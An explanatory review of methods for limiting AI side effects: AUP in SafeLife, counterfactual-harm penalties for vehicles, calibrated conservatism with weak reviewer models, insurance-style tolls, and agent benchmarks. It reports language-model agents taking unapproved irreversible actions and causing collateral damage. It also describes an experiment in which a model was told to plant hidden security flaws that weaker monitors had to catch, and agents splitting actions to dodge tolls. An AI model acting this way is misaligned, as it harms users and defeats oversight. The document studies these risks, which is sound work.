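SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent earns points for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing and are easy to damage. No cells appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past. The levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

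Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used the game to test attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goals. The alternative at each step was the no-op. The exact values of the goals were too hard to calculate, so neural networks learned them in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a network learned to summarise what the agent saw as a single number.
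2. That number became the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of it the agent could obtain after each action, including the no-op.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the task with a penalty for changing that obtainable amount. The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The agent therefore needed only the network's estimate of one value for the no-op, and never had to predict what the world would look like if it did nothing.

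To score side effects, Turner and colleagues ran each level without the agent and measured how much the green cells at the end of the actual game differed from that result. The penalty used a stepwise inaction baseline, but the score used an ordinary inaction baseline, so the agent could not get a good score just by keeping its own penalty low. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty. The last column describes an agent penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state.

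| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
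| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because almost nothing in those levels moves by itself. In the last task, where yellow cells keep appearing, the penalty left the agent wandering about, as expected from the gridworld arguments about starting-state baselines.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because goals are correlated, which is also their explanation for why random goals worked in the gridworlds. Their results only partly support this. When they replaced the learned summary with a random formula applied to the agent's view, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but only slightly in the others. The auxiliary goal didn't have to reflect human preferences, but reflecting the structure of the level apparently helped.

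Further tests on the easiest building task varied the final penalty weight μ and the number of auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goals | μ | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With the weight μ set to 0.1, using one goal halved the side effects with almost no loss of reward. At μ = 0.5 the agent lost more than half its reward, and at μ = 5 it stopped moving. Adding goals also made the agent less useful, although in the gridworlds more goals had reduced side effects without affecting the task. This difference surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it.

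Most agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on, which is the main limit of these results. When every episode took place in a new level, AUP with one goal lowered the side-effect score only from 5.04 to 3.93, and the reward fell from 32.1 to 26.1. Using a richer, 16-number summary kept the reward at 32.0 with a similar side-effect score. The penalty also does nothing to prevent damage while the agent is still learning.

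### Braking as the alternative

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained simulated vehicles to avoid counterfactual harm, which is the loss a vehicle causes compared with what a default action would cause in the same case. Doing nothing is a poor default for a moving vehicle, so the researchers used braking. A rover had to drive around a U-shaped track without knowing exactly how slippery it was, and its default was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the middle of the track. A tractor-trailer had to park, and its default was to brake as hard as possible without turning the wheel.

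Half the rovers and 22% of the trucks started in situations where the default would break a safety limit. This is a problem for a common training method that raises the penalty for violations until they stop. If some violations are unavoidable, the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalised only the part of a violation that the vehicle had caused:

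harm = max(0, v − max(0, v₀))

Here v is the worst violation from that moment on under the learned policy, and v₀ is the worst violation under the default. Negative values mean that the vehicle stays within the limit. If the learned policy overshoots by 3 units, the harm is 2 if braking would have overshot by 1, and zero if braking would have overshot by 4. Because of the inner maximum, the learned policy is not penalized for staying within the limit by a smaller margin than the default. If braking would have left 2 units to spare and the learned policy leaves half a unit, the harm is zero.

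The simulator used the same chance events, such as changes in friction, in both runs. It followed the default for five steps with the rover and four with the truck, and a network estimated what would happen afterwards. These calculations added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the truck's.

Vaskov and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the limit, testing each from 20,000 starting points. The table shows six of the ten. "Safe" is the percentage of vehicles that stayed within the limits, and "goal" is the percentage that safely reached the goal. Both count only starts from which the default would have been safe. "Harm" is the percentage that did worse than the default.

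| What training penalised | Rover: safe / goal / harm | Truck: safe / goal / harm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of any violation, easy starts only | 93 / 92 / 10 | 91 / 90 / 18 |
| Chance of any violation, easy starts only | 96 / 96 / 5 | 94 / 91 / 16 |
| Doing worse than the default on average over all starts | 96 / 96 / 6 | 80 / 79 / 23 |
| Doing worse than the default on average from each situation | 97 / 97 / 5 | 92 / 90 / 14 |
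| Size of counterfactual harm | 96 / 96 / 5 | 94 / 93 / 11 |
| Chance of counterfactual harm | 99 / 99 / 2 | 93 / 93 / 17 |

The third row shows that comparing averages across all starts can hide harm from individual starts. Suppose braking overshoots by 5 units from one start and by nothing from another, an average of 2.5. A policy that overshoots by 1 unit from both has a lower average, but it crashes from the second start, where braking would have been safe, and the harm penalty counts that crash.

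With each vehicle, one version of the harm penalty came first or equal first on all three measures, but the best version differed between the two vehicles. For the truck, causing no harm at all often required braking at exactly the maximum rate, which the learning method rarely tried, so penalising the size of the harm worked better. A method trained to reduce harm should lead on the harm measure, so the results for reaching the goal are more informative. On that measure, though, the margin over the best rival in the full comparison was only about one percentage point for the truck.

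These experiments test a relative objective, but under favourable conditions. The researchers designed the defaults by hand, used only one vehicle at a time, and had a simulator that revealed every chance event, which a truck on a real road would not have. The default was not the safest possible policy, since the trained vehicles sometimes avoided a violation from starting states where braking would have caused one.

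### Adjusting the penalty while a language model works

AUP needs a value for every auxiliary goal, and the designer has to choose a penalty weight in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove both requirements for agents built on language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any source, such as smaller models that review each proposed action. The penalty for action a is

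Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from reviewer i and a₀ is a cautious default. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − μΔ(a), where U is its own score for the action. This happens while the agent is working, so nobody has to retrain the model. As in AUP, gains count as well as losses, so an action that the reviewers rate above the default also incurs a penalty.

After each action, the method checks the loss ℓ, which runs from 0 for an acceptable result to 1 for a failure, and updates the penalty weight:

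μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a failure raises μ by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so μ is steady when one action in twenty fails.

Adding up the updates over T actions gives

average loss = α + (final μ − initial μ)/(ηT)

The final μ can't be arbitrarily large. Above some level M, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so the agent always takes the default. The default causes no loss, and μ falls again. It can therefore exceed M by at most η, which means that

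average loss ≤ α + ((M − initial μ)/η + 1)/T

If M is 3, μ starts at zero and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/T. With a target of 5%, the guaranteed limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It assumes that the default is always safe, that every other action gets at least some penalty, and that someone can observe the loss. Random errors in the observed loss average out over time, and a limited delay adds only a temporary error. But a consistent bias remains, so the true failure rate can stay above the target if the checks always miss a certain kind of damage.

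The guarantee holds even with poor reviewers, and good ones mainly make the agent more useful at a given failure rate. If the reviewers barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, μ rises until the agent takes the default more often. Suppose an action can gain at most 0.8 over the default. If harmful actions have a penalty of at least 0.4, μ = 2 excludes them all, but if the penalty can be as low as 0.1, excluding them may require μ = 8.

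#### The coding experiment

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches: one in 9–12 rounds of work, one in 5–8 and one in 1–4. Half the time, they secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the longest patch. The default was the shortest patch, which never contained a planted flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored every patch after seeing four random files from the project. The agent's score for a patch was proportional to the number of rounds it took.

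The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how many problems a rule would solve by choosing randomly between the longest and shortest patches, in whatever proportion gave the same rate of planted flaws.

| Method | Planted flaws accepted | Problems solved | Problems solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
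| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the longest patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to each target, as the theory predicts. But it solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than random choice would, or about one percentage point more. So the reviewers' comparison with the default seems to have added little here. The method's practical advantage over random choice is that it finds the right level of caution without anyone knowing in advance how often the model will plant a flaw.

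This advantage was clearer when Overman and Bayati raised the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% for 100 problems. With a target of 5%, their method accepted flaws in 6.1% of these cases. A majority vote of the reviewers, with a threshold that also adapted over time, accepted them in 18.2%.

The flaw rate also stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%, with a target of 10%, under four rules for choosing the default, such as using the patch with the highest average score from the reviewers. This suggests that the calibration can tolerate some variation in the default, but the choice could still affect the number of problems solved, which the comparison doesn't cover. Some of these rules could also select a flawed patch as the default, and then the guarantee would no longer apply.

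The experiment tests whether weak reviewers can limit deliberate sabotage, which is different from preventing accidental side effects. The sabotage was also easy to avoid in principle. Only the longest patch ever contained a planted flaw, so a rule that always chose the middle patch would have accepted no planted flaws.

#### Text games and changing seasons

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five Haiku reviewers each judged one ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. The default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

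| Method | First game: violations / reward | Second game: violations / reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% / 35.0 | 0% / 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% / 39.5 | 6.1% / 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% / 49.0 | 8.2% / 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% / 55.5 | 12.0% / 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% / 54.0 | 30.0% / 435.0 |

In the first game, a target of 15% greatly reduced violations with no apparent loss of reward, while in the second it reduced the reward by about a fifth. Sonnet also counted the violations, both to choose the default and to calculate the loss, so a violation it missed would not affect the result. An agent that already has this count for every action could rule out the bad ones directly. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about harm that becomes apparent only after the agent has acted.

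Overman and Bayati compared their calibrated method directly with ordinary AUP only in a gridworld. An agent crosses a field where animals are common in summer and rare in winter, and its default is to stay still. The calibrated agent harmed animals on about the same share of steps as an AUP agent with μ fixed at 0.2 (22.9% and 22.5%), but it earned more reward (70 against 62). Its rate of harmful steps also varied less between runs.

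However, the loss was the same whether a step harmed one animal or ten. In a pair of sample journeys, the calibrated agent harmed fewer animals than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total was slightly higher. Controlling how often harm occurs doesn't control the amount of harm. Overman and Bayati also warn that their method is not well suited to preventing extremely rare catastrophes.

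### Setting the default by contract

All these studies let the researcher choose the default. A company that runs an agent might choose one that makes its own risky actions look good. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurance contract fix the default before the agent starts work. For each action, the contract would specify the least committing step that serves the same purpose. The default would be to save a draft instead of sending an email, prepare a payment for approval instead of making it, or log a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table.

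The agent would pay a toll for each action that affects the outside world:

toll = ρ(loss if it acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the default)

The function ρ measures risk and can give extra weight to large losses. Chen's standard version is (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where L is the loss, E is the average and γ sets the degree of caution. With γ = 1, a 1% chance of losing 10 units has a risk of about 5.4, although the average loss is 0.1. If the default loses nothing, the toll is also about 5.4. If the email is an evacuation warning, saving a draft may be riskier than sending it, in which case the toll is negative and the agent receives no penalty.

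The agent starts with a fixed budget, and a separate program allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its side effects fits within what is left. With a budget of 100 and estimates of 30, 50 and 40, the program would allow the first two actions. With 20 left, it would block the third, replace it with the default or ask a person. The estimates have to come from a simulator, a causal model or past records, so the proposal still needs a model of the alternative. If there is, say, a 95% probability that none of the estimates is too low, there is at least a 95% probability that the total of the actual side effects stays within the budget.

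Chen also considers agents that split a risky action into small ones. The contract can charge for each increase in a running total, so that the small actions together cost as much as the single large one. If the price of a total exposure E is E², one payment of 4 units costs 16, and four payments of 1 unit cost 1, 3, 5 and 7, which also add up to 16. This works only if the contract counts all the payments together, so an agent could still avoid the higher price by using another account or company that the contract doesn't cover.

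This proposal has proofs but no experiments, and Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent safer overall. The agent might respond to a toll by causing more harm elsewhere, or it might refuse the job because it has no less risky way to do it. Chen's companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), applies the scheme to agents that use software tools and measures the share of consequential actions that the program allows at each budget. In every setting, the program refused actions when the budget was low and allowed more as the budget grew. That share measures how much the agent is allowed to do, not how much damage the scheme prevents.

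### Counting changes nobody asked for

Other work on language-model agents measures side effects during ordinary tasks without giving the agent a relative objective. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading models on office-style work with harmless instructions. The tasks contain traps, such as an ambiguous name or a record linked to others, and the benchmark checks whether the user had authorised every change the agent made. Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so completing a task is weak evidence that the agent avoided side effects.

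Checking each step for authorisation is stricter than comparing the final result with an untouched state, which may miss a file that the agent deleted and later restored. *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses both kinds of check in a simulated office with a calendar, email and task list. A program repeats the agent's actions from the original state and fails the run if anything outside the goal has changed. This is a starting-state comparison that exempts the intended effect, which is easy to define here because every task lists its required changes. The program also fails the run if the agent took an irreversible step, such as sending an email, without the user's approval.

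The small model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 tasks and took 94 irreversible steps without approval. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it completed more than 99% of the tasks with no violations. The training rewarded the model for reproducing the examples and did not penalise differences from an untouched state. A model can therefore learn to avoid side effects in a familiar setting without a relative objective.

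The habit carried over poorly to an online shop with tools the model had never seen. Training on a cleaned-up set of examples raised the model's success rate from 74% to 83%, but the trained model paid, cancelled or refunded without approval 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 before training. Writing each tool's effects into its description reduced the number of unapproved actions only to 19.

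Another version learned from pairs of good and bad actions through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which scores the model's choices relative to a frozen, earlier copy of the model. It acted without approval 5 times, compared with 24 for a model that had the same extra training without the pairs, but its success rate was lower, at 67% compared with 84%. This comes closest to a relative objective, but DPO compares how likely the current and earlier models are to write the same response. It doesn't account for what the shop's records would look like if the agent had left them alone.
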